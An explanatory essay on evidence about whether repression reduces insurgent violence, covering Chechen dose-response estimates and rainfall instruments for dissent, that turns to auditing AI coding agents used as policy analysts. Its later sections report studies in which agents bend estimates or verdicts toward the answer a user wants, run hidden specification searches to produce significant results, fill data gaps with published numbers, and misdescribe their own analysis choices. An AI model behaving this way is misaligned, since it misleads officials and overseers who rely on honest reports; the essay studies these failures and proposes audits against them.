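Lyall compared shelled villages with villages that were not shelled. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works*, studied the amount of government violence, using monthly counts for 14 Chechen districts from 2000 to 2012. His measure covers everything from arrests to air strikes. He estimated a dose-response curve, which gives the expected number of rebel attacks at each level of government violence in the previous month.

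Predicted rebel attacks rise and then fall as government operations increase. The model predicts less than one attack the next month with no operations, 18 after 100 operations, and less than one after 250. Going from none to 100 therefore looks like severe backlash, and going from 100 to 250 looks like overwhelming deterrence. On such a curve, a claim that "more repression" raises or lowers attacks is meaningless unless it gives the starting point and the size of the increase.

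Zhukov's explanation is that civilians cooperate with whichever side is less dangerous to support. Moderate repression harms many bystanders without making it too dangerous to support the rebels, who can still replace their losses. Beyond some threshold of repression, the rebels can no longer replace their losses, even if the government is killing more innocent people than they are.

The rising part of the curve has more data behind it than the falling part. The average district had 17 government operations a month, and few came near 250. A second version of the model, which allows a sudden break, puts the threshold at 187 operations and predicts 297 rebel attacks just below it. The highest monthly count in the data is 64, so the model is extrapolating far beyond the data there. Confounding could also affect the whole curve, because governments escalate where rebels are strongest. Zhukov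 gave more weight to months in which the level of violence was unusual for the circumstances, but this can only adjust for circumstances he measured.

Using the smooth version of the model, he found a similar shape in most of 71 other countries (60 to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset). The thresholds varied greatly and were typically far above the usual level of repression. Many governments never reached them, and in a few countries attacks rose at every level of violence observed.

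These results do not invalidate Lyall's, because a single strike on a village that already lives with garrisons and sweeps is a different treatment from a change in the number of operations across a district. But an official who read Lyall as support for a modest crackdown could recommend a level of operations at which Zhukov's curve shows more attacks.

### From Chechen villages to another country

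Transport means applying an estimate obtained in one place to another. It requires either evidence that whatever changes the effect's size or sign is distributed similarly in both places, or data to adjust for the differences.

Suppose shelling a village prevents one attack if the fighters are local and causes one if they come from outside. If three-quarters of the villages in one country have local fighters, the average effect there is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1), or −0.5 attacks per village. In a country with the opposite proportions, it is +0.5. A minister in the second country who relied on a flawless study of the first would wrongly conclude that shelling reduces attacks on average in their own country.

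Lyall argued that his findings would probably hold in other conflicts because about two-thirds of civil wars since 1945 were at least partly ethnic, like Chechnya's, and Chechnya's income was between Afghanistan's and Iraq's. Those similarities support his argument only if ethnicity and income determine how insurgents respond to shelling. Other features of his case may matter more, such as rebels organized by village and a Russian public that hardly objected to the army's conduct. Zhukov (2026), in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, argues that a combatant can keep up such violence if it targets precisely or can survive without civilian cooperation. The Russian army had resources from outside Chechnya, but a government that depends on local recruits and informers may be unable to keep fighting if it angers them.

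Even within the North Caucasus, nationalist and Islamist rebels reacted differently to government coercion, according to research by Monica Duffy Toft and Zhukov summarized by the Blavatnik School of Government (2015). *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* found a reaction to civilian casualties in Afghanistan but no similar one in Iraq, and suggests that such effects may be specific to each conflict.

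In Iraq, by contrast, raids were followed by more roadside bombings in the short run than milder measures such as detentions. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes a study that matched the two on location and on earlier bombing trends. It found about one additional bombing for every two or three raids, within roughly three kilometres and 10 to 12 days. Lyall studied a different country and tactic, and he compared shelled villages with villages that escaped shelling but remained under occupation and subject to sweeps. He acknowledges that his study can't show whether trying to win the population over would have reduced attacks more, because Russia did not try it.

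An advisor could accurately tell a minister in another country that shelled Chechen villages had about a quarter fewer recorded insurgent attacks in the 90 days after shelling than similar villages that were not shelled, and that the shelling probably caused the difference if attacks in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It could add that backlash within three months is not inevitable. It could not predict a 24% reduction in the minister's own country without evidence on how militants there recruit, where they could move, and what they would do after the third month, which the Chechen study cannot provide.

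## Rainfall as an instrument: when repression anticipates dissent

Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, argue that governments repress in expectation of dissent and dissidents act in expectation of repression. A government that expects trouble can ban a march before it starts, and activists who expect a beating can stay at home. In both cases, there is no protest to record. Datasets contain the events that still happen after both sides have adjusted, and retaliation models like Jaeger and Paserman's use only those events.

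Ritter and Conrad estimate the effect of dissent on repression, meaning how much a protest, riot or strike leads the government to respond with force. A minister considering a crackdown instead needs to know the effect of repression on later violence. An advisor that cited Ritter and Conrad's results as evidence that crackdowns work or fail would be reversing cause and effect.

The study still matters to the minister because anticipation distorts the evidence on both questions. In a hypothetical country, activists plan ten protests in each of ten towns and none in ten others. The government bans assembly in the first ten towns, which stops eight protests in each. The records then show two protests in each town with a ban and none in the towns without one. The bans seem to provoke protests, although they prevented 80. The confounder is planned dissent, which a database of events misses when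 the planned protests don't take place.

### Who still protests after a curfew

Ritter and Conrad's argument depends on resolve, a group's willingness to bear the costs of protesting. For example, 100 opposition groups might be ranked by resolve from 1 (lowest) to 100. On an ordinary day, a group protests if its resolve is above 20, so 80 groups do. A curfew raises that threshold to 70, so only 30 groups protest. If police violence disperses every group with a resolve of 75 or less, it disperses 55 of the 80 groups that protest without a curfew (69%), but only 5 of the 30 that defy one (17%).

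A government that hasn't tried prevention therefore has good reason to answer protests with force. One that has tried it, for example by imposing a curfew, faces the people it failed to deter, and may repress harder or make concessions. Ritter and Conrad predict that dissent will increase repression where governments do not repress preventively, and that the two will have no clear relationship where they do.

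Fear can also prevent protests entirely. If activists are sure that the army would shoot, a country may record no protests and no shootings, just like a country where nobody has a grievance.

### Rain and the two stages

To get around this problem, Ritter and Conrad used rain as an instrumental variable for dissent, much as a lottery for battalions could serve as one for crackdowns. For the instrument to be valid, rain must change the amount of dissent (relevance), be as good as random, and affect repression only through dissent (the exclusion restriction).

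A hypothetical country has 40 protests and 12 violent police responses per 1,000 dry days, and 20 protests and 7 violent responses per 1,000 wet days. Rain reduces protests by 20 and violent responses by 5, so the estimated effect of one protest is 5 / 20, or 0.25 violent responses. This estimate compares wet days with dry ones, and neither the activists nor the police chose which days would be wet.

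With several instruments and control variables, researchers do the same thing in two regressions:

- Stage 1: dissent = a + b₁ × (log of rainfall) + b₂ × (day's share of annual rainfall) + b₃ × urbanization + error
- Stage 2: repression = c + β × (dissent predicted by stage 1) + d × urbanization + error

The second stage uses only the dissent that rain and urbanization predict. Differences in resolve that are unrelated to both remain in the first stage's error, so they drop out of the estimate of β.

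Ritter and Conrad applied this to 1,159 provinces in 54 African countries from 1990 to 2012, with one observation per province per day, over six million in all. They counted demonstrations, riots, strikes and other anti-government violence in a database built from news agency reports, and took rainfall data from satellites and rain gauges. A second analysis covered the 48 contiguous American states from 1974 to 1995.

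The estimate applies to dissent that the weather can change. A student who is undecided about joining a march may stay in if it rains, but a bomb maker probably won't cancel an attack, so the results are weak evidence about terrorism. Rain also can't be used to answer the minister's question, because it affects dissent directly by keeping protesters at home. That question requires an instrument that affects dissent only through repression.

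### What the corrected estimates support

Ritter and Monroe (2024) published a correction to *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* with new versions of both main tables. (Courtenay Conrad now publishes as Courtenay Monroe.) The estimates below come from the correction. Each is the change in the number of repressive responses per additional dissent event.

| Sample | Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
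|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, all provinces | Ordinary regression | 0.233 | 0.227 to 0.239 |
| Africa, all provinces | Rain as instrument | −0.088 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Africa, non-democracies | Rain as instrument | 0.002 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| Africa, democracies | Rain as instrument | 0.271 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| United States | Ordinary regression | 0.251 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| United States | Rain as instrument | 0.297 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

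The ordinary estimate for Africa, 0.233, suggests that about one dissent event in four provokes repression. With rainfall as the instrument, the estimate for all of Africa has a standard error of 0.092, and its confidence interval includes zero but excludes 0.233. The effect is clearly positive in African democracies and in the United States, and close to zero in African non-democracies.

This pattern fits the theory if democracies do less preventive repression, as Ritter and Conrad assume. The difference between African democracies and non-democracies is 0.269, or about 3.1 standard errors.

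However, the standard errors are probably too small, because a storm soaks many neighbouring provinces at once and the table notes mention no adjustment for this. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found that standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect of rain in up to 99% of cases. Poliscidata's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* summarizes a study that checked a well-known American result against 73 years of real weather, because the usual methods may understate the uncertainty. If the true standard errors were twice as large, the gap between African democracies and non-democracies would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

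The estimate for all of Africa has another problem. It is −0.088, which is lower than the estimates for both groups of countries, although an average of 0.002 and 0.271 should fall between them. This can happen because the first stage has opposite signs in the two groups. For a given amount of rain, a day with a larger share of the year's rainfall has more dissent in non-democracies (a coefficient of 0.041) and less in democracies (−0.025). Democracies, which supply 21% of the observations, then get a negative weight. A rough calculation with this measure of rain alone gives

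(0.79 × 0.041 × 0.002 − 0.21 × 0.025 × 0.271) / (0.79 × 0.041 − 0.21 × 0.025) ≈ −0.05.

An advisor therefore shouldn't quote −0.088 as the average effect of dissent in Africa. When effects vary, the usual interpretation of such an estimate requires monotonicity, meaning the instrument never pushes some people towards the treatment and others away from it. Even small violations can matter. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that used social pressure to raise voter turnout. Even with 229,435 observations, the analysis could show, at 95% confidence, that the result was robust only to about 0.65% of people reacting in the opposite way.

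The theory also does not fit the instrument well. It attributes the near-zero effect in non-democracies to the resolve of people who protest despite preventive repression. But the estimate covers only protests that rain can stop, and people who stay home because of rain are unlikely to be the most resolute.

Finally, Ritter and Conrad used a country's democracy score as a stand-in for preventive repression, but democracies also differ from other countries in their courts, police and press. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2024) measure preventive repression more directly in *Surveillance of Repression*, using security alerts that warn of protests in advance. They reason that preventive repression makes protests less predictable. They found that governments with additional resources do more to prevent protests but do not suppress more of those that occur.

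### Other routes from rain to repression

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes exclusion as the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption of the method. Randomizing the instrument does not guarantee that the assumption holds. In one of the paper's examples, some physicians receive a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. Even if chance decides who gets a letter, it may also prompt a physician to do other things for a patient's health, and researchers comparing patients would then credit those benefits to the vaccine.

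Ritter and Conrad argue for exclusion on the grounds that the leader who orders repression isn't out in the rain, and the officers who are have incentives to obey. In Bangkok in 2012, for example, police turned out in large numbers to control a protest in a downpour. Ritter and Conrad accept that some officers shirk, but expect this to be random. If officers shirk more when it rains, however, rainfall affects repression directly, which violates the exclusion assumption.

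Rain could also affect repression in other ways:

- Floods can keep troops from reaching a town. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog notes that heavy rains in Zambia cut off whole districts for months. It also describes a study that found no effect of rainfall on the extent of usable roads, which its author considers suggestive but not definitive.
- Rain can shrink a march from 10,000 people to 500. The data still count one event, but the police may respond differently.
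- Reporters may stay indoors, so that a beating on a wet day never reaches the news agencies.

Forecasts are a more fundamental problem because they bring back the anticipation that the instrument was meant to remove. Ritter and Conrad concede that a government expecting rain to keep protesters at home may send fewer agents. They don't count this as a violation of the exclusion restriction, because rain still affects repression through dissent. But the dissent in this case is what the government expects, and the regression uses the dissent that occurred. If officials send half the usual police because of the forecast and the crowd turns up anyway, rain has reduced repression without reducing dissent.

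A small direct effect can cause a large error, because the method divides it by rain's effect on dissent:

estimate = true effect + (direct effect of rain on repression) / (effect of rain on dissent).

In the invented country, suppose that 2 of the 5 missing police responses happened because officers stayed indoors. The true effect is then 3 / 20, or 0.15, and the estimate of 0.25 is too high. If rain had prevented 4 protests instead of 20, the same 2 responses would have raised the estimate to 0.15 + 2/4, or 0.65.

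In Africa, a direct effect could create the contrast between democracies and non-democracies. Dividing the same direct effect by first-stage coefficients with opposite signs biases the two estimates in opposite directions. If the day's share of annual rainfall were the only instrument, a true effect of 0.10 in both groups and a direct effect of −0.004 would produce estimates of about 0.00 and 0.26, close to the published figures. That direct effect is a tenth to a sixth the size of rain's effect on dissent. This calculation leaves out the other measure of rain, so it shows how fragile the contrast could be without proving it false.

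Mellon searched systematically for such violations in *Rain, rain, go away* (2025). If one study uses rain as an instrument for protest and another uses it for income, each reveals a possible violation in the other, because rain may affect the outcome through both. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. An earlier draft, discussed in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), counted 137.

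These 194 variables are only potential violations, because a variable linked to rain causes bias here only if it also affects repression by a route other than dissent, and many may not do so within a single day. But Mellon also used sensitivity analysis to estimate how much bias the violations could cause, and found many of them large enough to overturn existing results. The problem affects much of political science. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* (2023), 18.6% of the instruments reviewed came from weather, climate or geography.

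### What an overidentification test can detect

Because Ritter and Conrad had two instruments, they could run an overidentification test, which checks whether the instruments imply the same effect. If both are valid and the effect is the same for everyone, the two estimates should differ only by chance. The corrected p-value is 0.061 for all of Africa, 0.408 for non-democracies, 0.656 for democracies and 0.283 for the United States. All are above 0.05, and Ritter and Conrad treat such results as support for using rain as an instrument.

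However, two invalid instruments can give the same estimate. Suppose each protest causes 0.2 police responses on average. Rain by one measure prevents 10 protests and directly prevents 3 responses, so the estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 3) / 10, or 0.5. Rain by the other measure prevents 20 protests and directly prevents 6 responses, so the estimate is (20 × 0.2 + 6) / 20, which is also 0.5. The test would detect no conflict, although both estimates are 2.5 times the true effect.

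This is a serious possibility here because both instruments come from the same daily rainfall figure. If wet weather keeps police indoors, it can bias the estimates from both. The test is more informative when the instruments, such as rain and a transport strike, have unrelated weaknesses. Even then, a high p-value may only mean that the estimates are too imprecise to reveal a conflict.

Data can sometimes disprove exclusion. *Instrumental Variables* explains that, when treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, the instrument's effect on the outcome equals the share of cases whose treatment it changes multiplied by the treatment's average effect in those cases. That average can't exceed one. Assuming that rain is random and never causes a protest, if it stopped protests on 2% of days but stopped repression on 3%, it would have to affect repression in some way other than by stopping protests.

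An auditor can also ask for a test in which dissent should play no part. If police make fewer planned house arrests on wet days in towns with no sign of protest, rain probably affects policing directly. Finding no difference, with a narrow confidence interval, would make the exclusion restriction more plausible.

### The 2024 correction

Ritter and Monroe corrected two errors. In the African data, they had failed to count events coded as organized dissent, which Avi Attar pointed out to them. In the American data, they had calculated annual rainfall with the wrong command in the statistics program Stata, "gen" instead of "egen". When summing, "gen" gives a running total, while "egen" gives the total for the whole group. If this difference caused the error and 10 millimetres fell on each of the first two days of January, the rain on January 2 would have counted as 50% of the year's total,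 however much fell later.

They state that the correction "does not significantly change our estimates or affect our substantive conclusions". The new tables mostly support this when compared with those in the manuscript of the original article. The instrumented estimate for all of Africa moved from −0.087 to −0.088, the one for non-democracies fell from 0.010 to 0.002, and the one for democracies stayed at 0.271. The American estimate fell by a quarter, from 0.397 to 0.297, but remained clearly positive. The American model failed the overidentification test in the manuscript (p = 0.040) but passes it in the corrected version.

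An error in the rainfall variable can't directly explain why the ordinary American estimate, which doesn't use rainfall, fell from 0.353 to 0.251. The manuscript's rainfall model also has 699,610 observations, but 48 states over 22 years have only about 386,000 state-days. The corrected table has 385,440 observations, a change the correction doesn't mention. An auditor could have noticed the impossible total in 2016 by multiplying the number of states by the number of days.

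An AI advisor may still give the old figures, because the manuscript remains online and a model may have learned from it. The correction is also easy to miss because the bibliographic site EconPapers lists it separately from the article, under Ritter and Monroe. A search for papers by Ritter and Conrad could turn up only the original.

For each study an advisor's recommendation depends on, the auditor should open the journal's own page and search for the title together with "corrigendum", "erratum" and "retraction". If the study has been corrected, the auditor should take the estimate, standard error and sample size from the corrected table and check whether the advisor's conclusion still follows. An advisor that gives the American effect as 0.397 has used the old version. A retraction is more serious because it withdraws the paper's findings, so the advisor should have to justify its recommendation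 without them.

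## AI analysts told which result the user wants

When an AI advisor analyses the data itself, the auditor has no published study to look up. Coding agents, which are language models that can open files and write and run statistical code, make such analyses easy to get. An official can give one a spreadsheet of raids and attacks along with a question, and the wording of the question often reveals the answer the official wants. The estimate should be the same whether the official writes "find out whether the raids worked" or "show that the raids worked", because the data are the same.

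### A merger with a known effect

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this with simulated data, so they knew the right answer. The data covered five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which took part in a merger. The merger eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average effect at the end of the period was therefore (8 + 10 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 4.17%.

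A competent analyst could also arrive at a lower figure, because the increases took up to two years to reach full size and some hospitals joined up to a year late. For example, a hospital that joined six months late has 30 months of data after joining. Its cardiology prices stay flat for 12 months, climb for 12 and remain 8% higher for the last 6, an average increase of 3.2%. The same calculation gives 7.3% for maternity and 4.0% for emergency care, or about 2.4% across all six departments. Allen and Peterson's benchmarks for a correct analysis that pools all departments and months are similar, at 1.8% with a standard difference-in-differences regression and 2.2% with a method designed for staggered starting dates.

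The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the neutral prompt, the user asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second prompt, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. Ten models answered each prompt 30 times and four answered it 15 times. The researchers then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, bringing the total to 2,160 responses.

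Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Estimates tended to be higher when the user asked for an increase. These four models were also among the most accurate under neutral wording, and Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability can trade off. They suggest that a model that can identify several defensible analyses and infer which result the user wants has more ways to produce that result.

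### Problems with the trade-off

The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the evidence that wording matters, partly because of how the researchers measured accuracy and stability. They measured accuracy by calculating the typical error (root mean squared error) of a model's neutral estimates in each of the six departments, then averaging the six results. If a model gave only an overall figure, they used that figure for every department.

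The average error is the same for a model that misses the effect and one that estimates the pooled average correctly. A model that always answers 0% is wrong by 8, 10 and 7 points in the three affected departments and right in the others, so its average error is 4.17 points. A model that always gives the correct pooled figure of 2.2% is wrong by 5.8, 7.8 and 4.8 points in the affected departments and by 2.2 in each of the others, which also averages 4.17.

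The stability measure is the proportion by which an estimate falls under pressure to find nothing:

(neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate,

again averaged over the departments. In three of the six, the true effect is zero, so an accurate model divides by a number close to zero. Suppose its estimate in the affected departments falls from 8% to 6%, a drop of a quarter, while its estimate in the unaffected ones moves from 0.1% to −0.1%. That trivial change counts as a drop of 200%, and the model's average drop is 112.5%. If the neutral estimate had been −0.1% and the pressured one −0.3%, the same trivial change would have counted as strong resistance to pressure.

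Dividing the change by the neutral estimate also favours models that exaggerate. A fall of two percentage points is half of a 4% estimate but only a tenth of a 20% estimate. Two models that respond equally to pressure can therefore appear to show a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to pressure, because the less accurate one started from a higher estimate.

The sample is small too. Even if the 14 models were independent, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company aren't independent. The shop version relabels the same numbers and multiplies them by 100. It shows that the results don't depend on medical vocabulary, but it is not a second task.

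The prompts also did not specify which departments or months the estimate should cover, so 2.2% and 8.3% (the eventual average in the three affected departments) are both correct answers to a reasonable version of the question. Few responses allowed for the gradual build-up in prices, and those that did came disproportionately from leading models that had been asked to show an increase. The pressure may have encouraged a better analysis in those cases.

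### Refusals that depend on the description

Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the prompts varied in how they framed the research and how strongly they pressed for a significant result.

The agents' estimates were stable under ordinary prompts. When a user asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search through many specifications as a legitimate part of careful analysis, they ran the search and reported inflated estimates, the kind of result they had refused to produce when asked directly.

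Inflation was greater where the research design left more choices to the analyst. Chance would produce this pattern. If there is no effect and an agent can try three independent specifications, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 40 specifications it is 87%. Specifications that use the same data are not fully independent, so the true probabilities are lower, but they still rise with the number of choices. Studies of repression involve many such choices, including which attacks to count and how many months to follow them.

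The problem persists in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of attempts produced a statistically significant result, compared with the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%.

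Some agents adjusted their p-values for multiple testing, but they chose which tests to count after looking at the data. Suppose an agent runs 40 independent tests but counts only five, and so requires a p-value below 0.01. The probability of at least one false finding is still 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tests the agent ran before relying on a memo's claim that the analysis "corrects for multiple testing".

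### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also satisfy the user without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent planned the analysis, ran it and wrote a conclusion 20 times under a neutral prompt and 20 times under a confirmatory prompt, which told it to favour results that agreed with the hypothesis.

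| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed only a little, but its verdict went from usually negative to almost always positive. Its neutral runs already produced an average of 53 estimates each, about ten of which would have significantly supported the hypothesis, so an agent could reach a favourable verdict by emphasizing those. Codex hardly changed, and just telling the agents that they held an anti-immigration view had little effect on their estimates or verdicts.

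Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing decision rules. A decision rule is a criterion, set in advance, for what counts as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Claude Code included an explicit rule in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended in a finding of support.

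However, the missing rules can explain only a small part of the change. Under the neutral prompt, 2 of the 9 runs without a rule and none of the 11 with one ended in support for the hypothesis. At those rates, about three of the 20 confirmatory runs would have ended in support, but 18 did. Only 12 of the confirmatory runs lacked a rule, so at least six of those 18 must have had one. Many agents evidently wrote a looser rule or ignored the one they had, since the number of conclusions citing a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. One agent adopted a new rule after seeing the results and counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction, whether or not they were significant.

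Balani and Panda tested interpretation alone by giving a model a fixed summary of statistics, so it had nothing to estimate. They combined four kinds of result with four instructions and collected 480 responses. When told to be brutally critical of a real effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on it in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look hard for positive signs in a study too small to settle the question, it misjudged the evidence in all 30, but mostly by concluding too confidently that there was no effect, which was not the result the user wanted.

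The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the AI judge that labelled the responses was inconsistent. It marked all 30 of the brutally critical responses about the genuine effect as changing "only" in tone, a label meant for responses whose conclusion was still correct, but it also marked 29 of them as factually wrong.

In the same experiment, none of the instructions changed the model's conclusion about a confounded result across 120 responses. This is encouraging, but the summary showed that the apparent effect disappeared after controlling for the confounder. A ministry can't run that check on its records of raids and attacks if nobody recorded the threat that prompted the raids.

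Sometimes an AI analyst should report that the analysis can't be done. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, included ten tasks that lacked necessary data or code. Claude Code recognized all ten when it had only the replication files. When it also had the published article and a prompt that encouraged it to match the published results, its success rate fell to 70%, and it filled gaps with numbers from the article. The researchers attribute the drop to the prompt, but the rate was already down to 63% when Claude Code had the article and a neutral prompt. Codex's rate was 90% with the article and a neutral prompt but 60% when the prompt encouraged matching, so the wording does appear to have worsened its performance. These percentages come from only three attempts at each of the ten tasks.

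Codex was more susceptible than Claude Code in that experiment but less susceptible in the one about immigration. The versions and tasks differed, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a company's agent is safe because it resisted pressure in a single test.

### Where the wording has its effect

The three main experiments seem to locate the distortion at different stages.

| | Evidence in the data | What changed with the wording |
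|---|---|---|
| Allen and Peterson | A real effect | The reported estimate |
| Asher and colleagues | Little or no effect | The search for specifications, and then the estimate |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Mostly non-significant estimates | The verdict |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers recorded the results. Allen and Peterson used GPT-5.2 to extract the estimates and told it to enter zero whenever a response concluded that there was no effect. Suppose a model estimates a 1.8% increase under both prompts, but calls it small under neutral wording and "no significant effect" under pressure. The extracted estimate falls from 1.8% to zero, although only the verdict has changed. Some analyses also changed, since the models were generally most likely to use fixed effects, which allow each hospital its own price level, under the neutral prompt. But it is unclear how much of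 the apparent shift in estimates was a shift in verdicts.

Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate an agent produced, whether or not its conclusion relied on it. If an agent runs the same 50 regressions under both prompts but bases its conclusion on a different one each time, the full set of estimates stays the same while the headline estimate changes. The auditor therefore needs the headline estimate, the full set it came from, and the written conclusion.

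### Asking the question in both directions

Allen and Peterson recommend repeating an analysis with neutral, confirmatory and disconfirmatory wording. To audit an advisor this way, the auditor first fixes the estimand in the prompt, so that the model can't answer a different question for each wording. For example, the prompt might ask how raids, compared with ordinary policing, changed recorded attacks over 90 days in the raided districts. The auditor then sends the three versions of the prompt with the same data, each in a new session.

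In an invented example, the results are:

| What the user wants | Estimated change in attacks (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To find out the effect | −5% (−14% to +4%) | Inconclusive |
| To show that raids reduce attacks | −12% (−20% to −4%) | Raids work |
| To show that raids do not reduce attacks | −4% (−13% to +5%) | Raids have no effect |

The neutral and negative versions have almost the same estimate, so the advisor has distorted only the verdict in the negative one. An interval that includes a 13% reduction doesn't show that raids have no effect. In the positive version the estimate has changed too, so the auditor compares the code. If the advisor dropped the capital city from the sample, it should be able to justify that choice without referring to the result.

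One run of each version is not enough, because an agent's answers vary even when the prompt doesn't. If the wording makes no difference, a single positive run still has a 50% chance of giving a more favourable estimate than a single negative one. With five runs of each, the chance that every positive run gives a more favourable estimate than every negative one falls to 1 in 252.

The estimates also have to be in the same units to be comparable. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told two agents to analyse the same American health survey, one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded, and Fa and Culjak present the results as conflicting. But one agent reported its estimate per 10 units of vitamin D and the other per single unit. Per 10 units, the depression score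 changed by −0.045 points (interval −0.068 to −0.023) in the first analysis and by +0.005 (−0.050 to +0.060) in the second. The second interval contains the first estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first.

An advisor can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test detects only sensitivity to the user's wishes and doesn't check whether the data can identify the effect. For example, an agent that compares average attacks in the 200 invented districts without knowing the threat level will report 3.8 extra attacks however the user words the request.

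Crude wording in a test prompt can also give false reassurance. The agents that Asher and colleagues tested would have looked trustworthy to an auditor who only asked bluntly for a significant result. The auditor should therefore obtain the official's original prompt and reverse only the preference in it. If the official asked for "the strongest case for extending the curfew", the auditor should ask for the strongest case for ending it. The AI may properly respond with two one-sided briefs, provided that it labels both as advocacy and gives the same estimate of the effect in each.

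### Committing to the prompt in advance

Preregistering the analysis can help prevent the distortion, but the plan for an AI analyst has to cover more than the statistics. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for experiments on agents, which requires researchers to specify the models, their settings and the complete text of every prompt. The exact wording matters because small changes to it can alter an agent's behaviour. A ministry could use the template for policy analysis and add the estimand, the number of runs and the decision rule.

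The experience with Claude Code suggests that someone other than the agent should apply that rule. Suppose the ministry decides beforehand to extend a curfew only if the whole interval lies below zero. An official or a few lines of code can then check the interval, so the agent doesn't give a verdict that it could adjust.

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, but records of past repression usually already exist. An official could privately try 20 prompts on those records and preregister the one that gives the answer they want. One safeguard is to commit to running the final analysis on a model that hasn't been released yet, since nobody can have tuned a prompt to it. Another is to withhold the data from some districts until the plan is final.

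Gunsilius and colleagues point out that specifying everything in advance would prevent an agent from choosing its analysis based on the results, but would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. They propose letting the agent choose its analysis and then measuring how much the choice depended on the results. This is possible because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found.

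The method reruns the agent on many subsamples of the data and records how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so more often when the result looks favourable, the original p-value is too small. The correction is

corrected p-value = original p-value × (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks this favourable / how often it chooses it overall).

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02, and it chooses the same analysis in 20% of all reruns but in 60% of the reruns where the p-value is 0.02 or less. The corrected p-value is 0.02 × 60/20, or 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%.

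The reruns can also contradict how an agent describes its own behavior. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

The correction assumes that the p-value would have been valid if the agent had chosen the analysis in advance, so it can't fix a comparison biased by confounding. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing any results. If an official reads a disappointing answer, rewrites the prompt and tries again, rerunning the agent with the final prompt will not reveal the earlier attempts.

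## Many AI analysts, one dataset

An official who never hints at a preferred answer can still get an unusual one, because even a simple analysis involves many choices. Suppose an AI analyst has to find out whether raids reduced attacks. It must choose:

- which attacks to count: all of them, only deadly ones, or only those on civilians;
- how long to follow each district: 30, 90 or 180 days;
- which districts to compare it with: all others, its neighbours, or districts with a similar history;
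- what to do with months of extreme violence: keep, cap or drop them;
- which of three statistical models to use.

Five choices with three options each, combined freely, give 3⁵, or 243, specifications, but the memo that reaches the minister usually reports only one. A sixth choice with three options would raise the total to 729.

Researchers first measured how much such choices matter by giving the same data to many human teams. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 found significant evidence that they did. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed a claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. Projects like these take months or years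 to organize, but AI agents can now repeat them in days.

### Nearly 5,000 runs and an AI auditor

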